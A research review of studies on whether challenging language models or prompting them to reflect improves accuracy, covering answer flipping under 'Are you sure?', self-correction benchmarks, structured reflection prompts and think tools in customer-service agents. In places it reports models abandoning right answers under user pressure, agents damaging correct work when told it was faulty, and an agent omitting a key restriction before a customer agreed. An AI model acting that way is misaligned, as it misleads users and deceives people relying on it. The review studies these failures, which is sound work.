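| Objects without naming another answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

The empty objection ("I think that's wrong") halved the model's accuracy. It repaired 15% of the wrong answers and spoiled 60% of the right ones, so it would help only a model that was right less than 20% of the time. The model repaired many errors only when the user supplied the answer. It didn't need the objection for that, since stating the right answer without saying that anything was wrong still repaired 57. (Most of the 15 apparent losses in the fourth row are mistakes by the software that matched answers to the key.)

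When the user kept asking again, the model had repaired only three of the 81 wrong answers by the tenth turn, and starting a fresh chat repaired none. In a test on four models, showing the model a sentence from a reference document repaired 67% to 76% of such errors if the sentence contained the answer and 2% to 12% if it didn't. Sentences without the answer also made the models lose some of their right answers, and they kept only 30% to 78% of them.

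When Tran let Qwen2.5-7B decline to answer, the model declined on 94% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 62% of those it had got right. Its refusals therefore gave some indication of which answers were doubtful, even though asking again didn't improve them.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect of naming an answer in SycEval, a benchmark that measures how readily models give in to a user. Only some of its objections name an answer. When they added one to an otherwise identical objection, the share of replies that gave that answer rose by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the objection. Qwen2.5-3B repaired 12.1% of its wrong answers after an objection that named no answer, and 77.8% after one that named the right answer.

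They also noticed that SycEval's objections end with an instruction to answer concisely, which experimenters add only to make grading easier. Moving this instruction into the original question reduced the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B spoiled from 54.7% to 42.8% and hardly changed its repairs. It made no difference to Qwen3-4B. The placement of such an instruction can therefore affect how much harm an experiment measures, depending on the model.

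For a coding agent, "Does the login fix handle a missing password field?" differs from "Are you sure the login fix works?" in the same way, because it names a specific case.

### Room to think again

The models in Tran's experiment gave short answers without being prompted to reason first. Lee tested how much this matters, using the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" on small open models. In one version, the model could write up to 96 tokens (word pieces), or a few sentences, before its final answer. In the other, it could write up to 1,024, or roughly a page and a half. The questions came from MMLU, which covers exam questions in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science.

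| Model and questions | First accuracy | Reply limit (tokens) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 66% | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 66% | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 70% | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 71% | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 77% | 1,024 | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 |

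When allowed longer replies, the Qwen models repaired far more of their wrong answers, while the share of right answers they spoiled changed much less. Lee concludes that tests with short replies mainly hide self-correction. OLMo-2-7B still lost a little accuracy on the science questions because its initial accuracy was above its break-even accuracy of 74%, though such a small loss could be due to chance.

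Lee's first answers, however, involved no reasoning, because the software read off which letter the model would choose immediately after the question. The challenge therefore gave the model its first chance to work through the problem, and much of the gain may come from reasoning it could have done at the start. Lee didn't run a comparison in which the model writes the same amount after "Continue", which would show whether the gain came from the challenge or from the extra reasoning. Challenging an agent that has already reasoned for several pages before it reports a fix probably won't produce a gain this large.

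Making a model less likely to change its answers can prevent repairs as well as damage. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activations so that it tended to keep its answers. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the adjustment cut spoiled answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut repairs from 13.8% to 1.5% and left accuracy unchanged. Lee also tried a system prompt that told the model to keep its answer unless it had grounds to switch, but neither rate changed measurably.

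### Errors a model can fix but doesn't

The strongest case for a simple cue comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*. Chat models read conversations with labels that mark who wrote each part, so Tsui could put a wrong answer, such as "3" for "What is 1 + 1?", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it. The model then continued from there. If it corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

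Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. The tests included 286 trivial questions and about 1,760 mathematics problems with a faulty solution.

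Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word works as a cue because a correction often follows it in the text models learn from. Tsui found almost no words like it in ordinary instruction data, but many in the data used to train reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that includes corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

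However, errors that an experimenter inserts differ from errors that a model makes itself. Few models would claim that 1 + 1 is 3, so a model that reads this claim already knows enough to reject it. A model's own errors tend to occur where it lacks a fact or has misunderstood the problem, and it still has that gap when it checks its answer. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made and left uncorrected when Tsui presented those errors as someone else's. The models could have fixed the errors they caught, but they may not have known enough to fix the rest. Tsui therefore warns against reading the 64.5% as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

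The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so $a$ in the break-even rule is zero, the change in accuracy equals the repair rate, and "Wait" can't lower accuracy. A developer who adds "Wait" to every answer would also add it to right ones, and Tsui's experiment doesn't measure how many of those the model would spoil.

Tsui wrote "Wait" into the model's own reply rather than asking a question from outside, so the model continued as though it had stopped itself. Most commercial models don't let developers write part of the reply in this way. The cue is also less useful for a model that already stops itself. On the benchmark, "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 90.8% without it. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot.

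### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Whether a second look helps also depends on what the model can check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed their own answers on six benchmarks. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability puzzles, in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%.

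The published counts are enough to calculate the rates for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions in many fields.

| Benchmark | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | +18.0 |
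| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 37% | +3.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | −0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 14% | +2.5 |

The first and last rows both report a gain, but the answers changed in different ways. On the puzzles, the model repaired most of its wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it initially got 22 of 200 questions right, then spoiled 17 of those and repaired 22 others. It seems to have replaced one set of guesses with another, and the net gain of five questions wasn't statistically significant.

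Stav and colleagues then looked at the 23 sub-tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two other models rated each sub-task for how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning it required. The average gain from self-correction rose with both ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning (1 would mean the two orderings match exactly). Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and fell by 4.3 points on recommending films. Accuracy on the first answer hardly predicted the gain (0.05). This is consistent with the break-even rule, because the repair and spoil rates differed so much between sub-tasks that they mattered more than initial accuracy.

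The review prompts gave the model much more guidance than "Are you sure?" would. For the satisfiability puzzles, the prompt included instructions to go through the clauses one by one and an explanation of when a clause holds. The first prompt had no such procedure, so better instructions at the start might have produced some of the gain. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare the review with fresh attempts that used the same amount of computing.

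Much of a coding agent's work is easier to check than to do, which is a reason for some optimism about asking it to check itself. For example, the agent can list the kinds of request a login page has to refuse and check each one. Whether a new page layout looks good is harder to check because, like recommending a film, it depends on taste.

### "Could you be wrong?"

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) takes its title question from research on human decisions, in which people judge better after they consider why they might be mistaken. Hills tried the question on ChatGPT-4o in three conversations. In the first, the model had to assign the names Sara and John to a list of words. It gave Sara "home" and "children", and John "salary" and "career". When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes.

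In the second, the model answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of an organ that doesn't exist, even though "I don't know or cannot answer" was one of the options. After the question, it said the disease appeared to be fictional. In the third, it explained the theory that people are less happy with their choices when they have more options, but left out the evidence against it. After the question, it brought up the dispute, which includes a review of 50 experiments that found an average effect close to zero.

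Hills ran each conversation more than ten times and got similar replies, so the examples show that the question can bring out relevant knowledge missing from the first answer. That can help a person who reads both replies. But Hills reports no error rates and doesn't compare the question with another follow-up, such as "Tell me more". All three first answers also had a known flaw, so a model that says "Yes, I could be wrong" after every answer would look just as good in these examples, even though it would cast the same doubt on correct answers.

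The first example also shows the gap between monitoring and control. The model named the stereotype and offered to revise the list if the user wanted something else, but it didn't change the list. An agent with no user to accept the offer might stop without revising it.

### Asking only about doubtful answers

The break-even rule applies to whichever answers are questioned, so a developer does better to question only those most likely to be wrong. In the example at the start, where 15% of wrong answers are repaired and 5% of right ones are spoiled, questioning every answer lowers the accuracy of a model that is 80% accurate by 1 point. If the developer can pick out a group of answers of which only half are right, questioning that group alone raises the group's accuracy by 5 points.

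Zhang trained small classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier picked raised it to 86.0%. But a classifier can block useful revisions. On the questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every classifier was tested on data separate from its tuning data.

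The rule also gives repairs and spoiled answers equal weight, though they often aren't equally important. Zhang suggests weighting spoiled answers by $\lambda$, which changes the break-even accuracy to $r/(r+\lambda b)$. If breaking a working login page is three times as bad as leaving a faulty one unrepaired, the break-even accuracy in the same example drops from 75% to 50%.

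## Does it matter what the question says?

The wording of a question can change how much damage it does. It's less clear that carefully designed questions help more than a plain request to reflect. The most direct test so far found almost no difference between the two. Most studies that report gains from structured questions gave the model more compute or didn't include a plain request for comparison.

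### How hard the wording pushes

Zhang compared five wordings of a review instruction on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Eleven models reviewed the same first answers under each wording. The neutral wording told the model to double-check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two wordings pressed the model harder to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch if its reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. Stronger pressure to switch led models to correct more wrong answers, but also to change even more right answers to wrong ones. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so the differences between the milder wordings could be due to chance.

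A short hint can also make results worse. Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Critique*, added the line "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to eight prompting methods and tested them with GPT-3.5-Turbo on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a common misconception. All eight methods scored lower with the line. Six of the scores without it came from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of those drops. Hou and colleagues ran the other two methods with and without the line themselves, and the scores fell from 85.8% to 59.9% and from 80.1% to 65.7%. The line may have led the model to suspect a trick in ordinary questions.

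The question "What is wrong with the login fix?" makes a similar suggestion, because it assumes there is a fault. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty.

### Six versions of one reflection

These results show that wording can make a review worse. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tests which part of a reflection prompt makes a review better. It compares six versions of the same forecasting system, built by adding or changing one part at a time. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, received 60 days of evidence about an armed conflict and had to predict whether deaths over the next two weeks would exceed 130% of their recent level. Deaths exceeded that level in 65 of the 310 test cases, which came from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and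 Ukraine.

In five of the versions, the model reflected once on its first forecast. Four of these used a set of diagnostic questions about how much evidence there was, how recent it was, whether two statistical models agreed, what the best counter-argument was, and where the forecast was weakest.

Some versions also used a set of seven diagnoses, each with its own follow-up action. If the model diagnosed conflicting sources, for example, it was to compare them one by one. If it diagnosed a mismatch between old and new evidence, it was to give more weight to the new. If several forecasts seemed plausible, it was to explore the alternatives. The seventh diagnosis, "confident", ended the reflection.

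Nemkova and Indukuri scored the versions by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the system's warnings that come true, and recall is the share of real escalations that it warns about. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct warnings}}{\text{all warnings} + \text{all escalations}}$$

A perfect system has an F1 of 1. The baseline gave 115 warnings and caught 25 of the 65 escalations, so its F1 was 50/180, or 0.278. The table shows the published F1 scores and counts calculated from those scores and the published recall.

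| Version | What happens after the first forecast | F1 | Warnings | Escalations caught (of 65) | Wrong forecasts (of 310) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 0.278 | 115 | 25 | 130 |
| Free reflection | The model reflects without set questions | 0.297 | 157 | 33 | 156 |
| Five questions | The model answers the questions, then stops or compares its sources | 0.296 | 158 | 33 | 157 |
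| Questions and vocabulary | The model also names a diagnosis, but every diagnosis except "confident" leads to the same comparison of sources | 0.304 | 152 | 33 | 151 |
| Random action | The model answers the questions, and the software picks one of the six other diagnoses at random and gives its action | 0.338 | 160 | 38 | 149 |
| Matched action | The model names a diagnosis and gets the action that belongs to it | 0.379 | 167 | 44 | 144 |

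The five questions made no measurable difference compared with free reflection. The two versions disagreed on 43 cases, and free reflection got 22 of them right while the five questions got 21. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in F1 runs from −0.041 to +0.040. The vocabulary added only 0.008 to F1. F1 rose more clearly when the follow-up varied from case to case, and was highest when the follow-up matched the diagnosis.

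Nemkova and Indukuri conclude that the action tied to a diagnosis matters, while the questions and the vocabulary do not. This fits the gap between monitoring and control. A model may correctly identify a conflict between its sources, but the diagnosis is of little use if every possible diagnosis leads to the same next step. Cao and colleagues' harness also ties an action, a fresh attempt, to the model's self-assessment.

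### How far to trust the ranking

The differences among the five reflecting versions are uncertain. Matched actions scored 0.075 higher than the vocabulary alone and 0.041 higher than random actions, but neither difference was statistically significant. Random actions also scored higher than the five questions, but not significantly. Nemkova and Indukuri estimate that their test had only a 7.4% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they saw between matched and random actions. Matched actions scored 0.101 higher than the baseline, with a confidence interval that excludes zero (0.020 to 0.185). But that comparison changes everything at once, including the number of calls to the model, which was six for matched actions and two for the baseline. The comparison with the vocabulary version is fairer because both made six calls.

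Every kind of reflection made the model warn more often, and every reflecting version got more forecasts wrong than the baseline did. F1 can rise despite the extra errors because it doesn't count correct predictions that nothing will happen. A system that always warned would have an F1 of 0.347, higher than every version except the one with matched actions. Free reflection caught 33 escalations with 157 warnings, the same number that picking 157 cases at random would catch on average. The matched version did better than chance, catching 44 where random picks would have caught about 35.

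So the five questions were tested on a task at which the model showed almost no skill. If it couldn't extract a useful forecast from the evidence, no question could have elicited one. The same questions might help on a task the model performs better on.

Matched actions may also have done better simply because exploring alternatives is a better instruction than comparing sources, rather than because they matched the diagnosis. About 77% of the diagnoses were that several forecasts seemed plausible, and another 17% were that sources conflicted. The instruction in the matched version was therefore to explore alternative forecasts in most cases, while in the vocabulary version it was to compare sources. A seventh version with the instruction to explore alternatives in every case would have tested this explanation.

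The "actions" were also only further prompts. When a model's diagnosis was too little evidence, it couldn't fetch more, only reason more carefully about what it had. In that sense the experiment compared different wordings, and the wording that mattered was in the follow-up prompts.

Nemkova and Indukuri repeated most of the test with GPT-4o, running each version once. F1 was 0.345 with random actions, 0.328 with matched actions, 0.304 with the vocabulary and 0.272 with the five questions. They report that random actions scored significantly higher than the five questions (p = 0.025). However, they used McNemar's test, which compares how many forecasts each version got right. The published scores imply 148 wrong forecasts with random actions and 123 with the five questions, so the significant difference appears to be a loss of accuracy with random actions, despite the higher F1.

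The gain from matching didn't carry over to 300 cases from 12 other countries either, where matched actions scored 0.280, the five questions 0.290, and the baseline 0.260. All of these tests supplied the evidence in advance and gave the model no tools. An agent that can open another file or run another test could use a diagnosis to find new information, so matching an action to the diagnosis might help more.

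### Five stages in one prompt

Much of the interest in structured self-questioning goes back to Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*. Their prompt tells the model to do five things in order:

1. Clarify its understanding of the text.
2. Make a preliminary judgment.
3. Critically assess that judgment, and reassess it if unsure.
4. Confirm a final answer and explain the reasoning.
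5. State its confidence from 0 to 100% and explain it.

The model receives all five instructions at once and works through them in a single reply, so it criticises a first judgment it has only just written. In the "Are you sure?" experiments, by contrast, the challenge comes after the model has finished its answer.

Wang and Zhao tested four models on ten language tasks, with 600 examples from each. On average, the five stages raised scores by 4.8% to 6.4% in relative terms compared with a prompt to think step by step. The gains were largest in law, where GPT-4's score for sorting European Union laws by topic rose from 37.4 to 43.8. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage rose only from 90.4% to 91.4%, a gain of six questions out of 600.

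The step-by-step prompt requires less writing from the model, so the two methods didn't use equal computation in this comparison. Wang and Zhao also compared the five stages with a majority vote over ten step-by-step answers, which uses more computation than the five stages. When both prompts included worked examples, the five stages scored 2.2% to 3.5% higher, so extra computation is unlikely to explain that gain. But Wang and Zhao report the best result from several runs, which can favour whichever method they ran more often or whose scores vary more. They also didn't compare the five stages with a plain "check your answer" prompt, so it's unclear whether the stages themselves were needed.

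The critical assessment sometimes led the model to replace a good judgment with a bad one. In one task, the model had to decide whether "excite" means the same thing in "Excite the neurons" and in a sentence about fireworks that excited a crowd. It first answered correctly that the meanings differ. On reassessment, it reasoned that both sentences involve triggering a reaction and changed its answer.

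Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. In *Think²*, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics was 74.3% with the five-stage prompt, compared with 78.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 80.7% with a plain request for the answer. Hou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 67.7% on TruthfulQA with the five-stage prompt, below the 70.4% that an earlier paper had reported for step-by-step reasoning.

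### Planning, monitoring and evaluation

The *Think²* prompt has three phases, based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. For a programming problem, the model first restates the task and outlines a plan. It then tracks its reasoning and checks for errors as it writes the code. Finally, it reviews the result against the tests in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent for this prompt, Wang and Zhao's five stages and ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

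| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B, step by step | Llama-3-8B, five stages | Llama-3-8B, three phases | Qwen3-8B, step by step | Qwen3-8B, five stages | Qwen3-8B, three phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.0 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 25.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| Writing Python (MBPP) | 69.8 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 | 79.4 |
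| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 49.8 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 53.0 | 50.7 |
| Finding and correcting errors (CorrectBench) | 75.0 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

With Llama-3-8B, which has no special training in reasoning, the three phases scored lower than step-by-step reasoning on four of the six benchmarks, often by a wide margin. With Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, they scored higher on five benchmarks, but always by less than one percentage point, and they scored almost six points lower on writing Python.

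The paper nevertheless reports a threefold increase in successful self-correction, based on a separate study in which people read Qwen's reasoning and looked for errors that the model made and then dealt with. With the three phases, the model improved its answer after 12 of 24 errors, compared with 7 of 43 under the other prompts. Almost half of those 43 errors came from a prompt that asked for the answer without intermediate steps, which left the model less room to show a correction. With step-by-step reasoning, the model recovered from 3 of 12 errors, too few for a firm comparison. The study didn't cover the five-stage prompt.

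The readers also judged the three-phase reasoning more trustworthy in 84% of comparisons, but its error rate wasn't significantly different from that of step-by-step reasoning. Readers may trust a reply more when it includes explicit monitoring and evaluation phases, because these make it look careful, even if the answer is no better.

Every prompt had the same limit of 2,048 new tokens, but the researchers didn't match how many tokens the model used across prompts. A shared limit can also put longer prompts at a disadvantage, because a model that uses tokens for planning and monitoring has fewer left for the solution. Qwen's low scores on competition mathematics may partly reflect this limit, since a reasoning model can use 2,048 tokens before it gets near an answer.

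### One critic or four calls

In MetaCrit, Hou and colleagues split the stages across four separate model calls. The first call answers the question. The second assesses whether that answer is valid but is not allowed to rewrite it. The third criticises the answer using that assessment, and the fourth combines everything into a final reply. The design follows Nelson and Narens' separation of monitoring from control.

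With GPT-3.5-Turbo, MetaCrit scored 94.1% on TruthfulQA, compared with 89.4% for the best rival, a prompt in which the model plays several experts. On CIAR, a set of 50 problems with misleading premises, MetaCrit scored 84% and the rival 82%, a difference of one problem. MetaCrit also improved a newer model's score on TruthfulQA, raising Claude Opus 4.6 from 94.3% with a plain prompt to 98.8%.

The methods in these comparisons used different amounts of computation. MetaCrit used about 4,000 tokens per question, five times as many as a single step-by-step answer, and cost $2.00 per thousand questions compared with $0.40. The expert prompt was closer to MetaCrit, at about 3,200 tokens, but its TruthfulQA score came from an earlier paper. A fairer test would spend the same $2.00 per thousand questions on generating five independent answers to each question and choosing among them.

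Hou and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. TruthfulQA accuracy dropped to 75.3% without the monitoring call and to 76.6% without the critical call. Each removal took away both a set of questions and a round of work, so we can't tell which caused the drop. Replacing the monitor's questions with an equally long but general request to think again would separate the two effects.

### Repeating the same fault

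All of these tests have a fixed answer, but an agent's work often has many acceptable results and several rules to follow at once. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested reflection on a small task of this kind. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

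A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy or closely imitate a question from the published tests. In half the sessions the models had to invent questions, and in the other half they had to find existing trick questions from elsewhere. Three language models graded the questions, and a question failed if any of them found a fault. Of the 256 first attempts, 59 passed.

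The software then had each model reflect on its failed questions and try again. The model explained the failure, picked out keywords and wrote instructions for itself. Each of these guided a separate new attempt. For a fourth attempt, the software asked for a replacement without any reflection. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. As in Renze and Guven's study, the models revisited only failures, so the score could not fall.

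Of the 567 new attempts that failed again, 484 (85%) had the same kind of fault as the original. A few faults, such as copying, accounted for most failures, so about 75% would still have matched if the kinds of fault had been shuffled at random among the failed attempts. The models therefore repeated their faults about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the model graders agreed only moderately with human graders.

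The simple retry did about as well as retries guided by keywords or by the model's own instructions. Explanations did somewhat better overall, but the difference wasn't reliable for most individual models. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from trying again. Models designed for extended reasoning gained no more than the others.

In one of the failures, OpenAI's o4-mini submitted one of the test's original questions, a puzzle about lily pads that double in area each day. It had reasoned that the puzzle was well known but not part of the test. After reflecting, it defended the choice and submitted the puzzle again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the original questions when asked, so o4-mini probably had the knowledge it needed. The generic request to explain the failure didn't lead it to compare its puzzle with those questions.

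A more specific question, such as "Is this puzzle one of the original test questions?", might have done so. The experiment didn't include one, and a fair test would have to ask it about every puzzle, copied or not. Weatherhead and colleagues recommend going further by having software or a human reviewer enforce the rules.

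## Do agents told to stop and reflect complete more tasks?

Developers can build reflection into an agent's harness, either by making the agent review its work at set points or by giving it a place to do so when it chooses. Simply telling the agent to reflect has done little to improve task success in most tests. The largest gain came from a prompt that also told the agent what to check.

### A tool that only records a thought

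In *The "think" tool* (March 2025), Anthropic described a tool that an agent calls like any other, with a piece of text as its only input. The tool adds the text to the record of the run, where the agent can read it later, and does nothing else. An agent handling a refund could call it after reading the customer's order, to work out whether the rules allow the refund before sending any money.

Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent talks to a simulated customer, has to follow a written company policy, and can change records in a database. The original release had 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

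For the airline tasks, Anthropic also used a prompt to instruct the agent to use the tool after receiving tool results, before acting or replying. The agent was to list the rules that applied, check that it had all the information it needed, compare its planned action with the policy, and look for errors in the tool results. The prompt then gave two worked examples, a cancellation and a booking with extra bags. Anthropic's table also includes extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it starts its reply.

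| Set-up | Airline, pass^1 | Airline, pass^5 | Retail, pass^1 | Retail, pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor extended thinking | 33.2% | 10.0% | 78.3% | 58.3% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 54.8% |
| Think tool | 40.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| Think tool and prompt | 58.4% | 34.0% | – | – |

The text of the post gives different airline figures from the table. It reports 57.0% with the tool and prompt and 37.0% with neither, a relative improvement of 54%, compared with 76% in the table. Each pass^1 figure in the table is a whole number of successes out of 250, which is consistent with five attempts at each of the 50 tasks. The figures in the text are not, so they may come from other runs, or Anthropic may have rounded them. Both sets of figures show a large gain.

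Most of the gain came with the prompt. According to the table, the tool alone added 7.2 percentage points and the prompt another 18.0. The tool alone left pass^5 on the airline tasks unchanged at 10.0%. Anthropic's claim that the gains lasted up to five attempts therefore holds only for the retail tasks and the airline tasks with the prompt. Anthropic didn't test the prompt without the tool, so the agent might have gained as much from reading the same list and examples in its ordinary instructions.

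The published figures also allow a rough check on luck. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, its pass^1 on that task is $p$ and its pass^2 is $p^2$. The average of $p - p^2$ over all tasks therefore measures how much results vary from run to run. For two set-ups with $N$ attempts each, the standard error of the difference in success rates on these tasks is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{(\text{pass}^1_A - \text{pass}^2_A) + (\text{pass}^1_B - \text{pass}^2_B)}{N}}$$

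The standard error is about 1.7 points on the retail tasks, so the tool's gain of 2.9 points could be chance. On the airline tasks, the standard error is about 3.3 points. The gain from the tool itself is just over two standard errors there, and the gain from the prompt is more than five.

However, many of the airline tasks were faulty. A Princeton University page titled *Benchmark* describes a cleaned version that keeps 26 of the 50. Some of the original answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the policy, so an agent that checked the policy carefully would have failed those tasks.

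Anthropic also added a version of the tool to its set-up for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. In the tool's description, Anthropic suggested using it to think of several possible fixes and judge which was simplest. Scores averaged 1.6% higher in 30 samples with the tool than in 144 without it. The reported effect size of 1.47 is this difference divided by the spread between samples, which implies a spread of about 1.1 points. Results on single tasks, which either pass or fail, would vary far more, so each sample is probably the score for a whole run of the benchmark. If so, the effect is well measured but small, at about eight more fixes in 500 tasks.

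Anthropic now recommends extended thinking over the tool in most cases. According to a note it later added to the post, extended thinking has improved and now provides similar benefits with better performance.

### Compulsory reflection

Using the tool was optional for Claude, at least without the prompt. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) made five other models call a think tool before every step, without a list of things to check. They ran each set-up three times on the τ-bench tasks and a set of phone tasks from another benchmark. The table gives pass^1 without the tool and with compulsory thinking.

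| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% → 59.7% | 43.3% → 35.3% | 39.3% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% → 65.5% | 44.0% → 52.0% | 46.7% → 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% → 69.6% | 50.7% → 42.0% | 24.9% → 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0% → 63.5% | 50.0% → 49.3% | 41.5% → 41.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8% → 66.7% | 45.3% → 40.7% | 38.1% → 37.1% |

Success fell in 10 of the 15 comparisons. Averaged over the models, it fell by 4.4 points on the retail tasks and 2.8 on the airline tasks, and rose by 0.8 on the phone tasks.

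Li and colleagues suggest that agents that think in private tell the customer less. In one retail task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order. The agent without the thinking tool explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep it. The agent that had to think first asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning this restriction, and the customer agreed.

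To test this explanation, the researchers took failed runs and added the missing information, which a successful run had included, to the agent's last message before the customer's decision. This corrected the agent's first database change in 11.7% of the runs where it had been wrong, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer. The effect on final success was much smaller. Adding the information recovered 20.3% of the failed runs, while only lengthening the message recovered 19.0%. Poor communication therefore seems to explain only some of the failures.

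When thinking was compulsory, a prompt telling the agent to disclose such information raised GPT-4o's overall success rate from 52.3% to 57.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2% to 62.6%. Both models still did better with the same prompt and no compulsory thinking, with GPT-4o at 60.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 64.8%.

Required reflection can also become a formality. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) had two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5, complete a five-point check after every three steps. The check covered the state of the work, consistency, assumptions, direction, and whether to continue. Each model worked on ten problems from each of six benchmarks, which included mathematics, coding and household planning.

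Huang examined 100 of Qwen's reflections and classified 90 as boilerplate, typically a statement that Qwen had found no contradictions and would continue. Across 120 runs, reflection changed an answer once, from one wrong answer to another. In 14 of its 60 runs, Llama got stuck repeating itself, often asking whether its answer was correct and then restating it. Huang writes that the reflecting agent never outperformed either a direct answer or the same agent without the check. In the published scores, however, it did slightly better than the agent without the check on two measures of household planning, though it never scored higher than both alternatives.

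### A null result near the ceiling

Both of Huang's models are from 2024. A study of engineering software used a much stronger one. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 short descriptions of physical situations, such as water flowing over a bump. The agent had to write the input files for a fluid simulator, run it and fix any errors. A case counted as solved if the computed flow was close enough to a reference solution. (CAE stands for computer-aided engineering.)

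In a test by Shi and Zhang, an agent solved 106 of 110 cases. They then added an instruction to reflect on the files and the script before running the simulator, and the agent again solved 106. They conclude that telling an agent to reflect adds nothing once it can run its work and repair it.

The comparison run succeeded on 96.4% of cases, leaving only four failures that the instruction could have prevented. Even if it had prevented all four and caused no new ones, the result wouldn't have been statistically significant, because four changes in the same direction happen by chance one time in eight. Each version ran only once, and although both failed four cases, they may not have been the same four.

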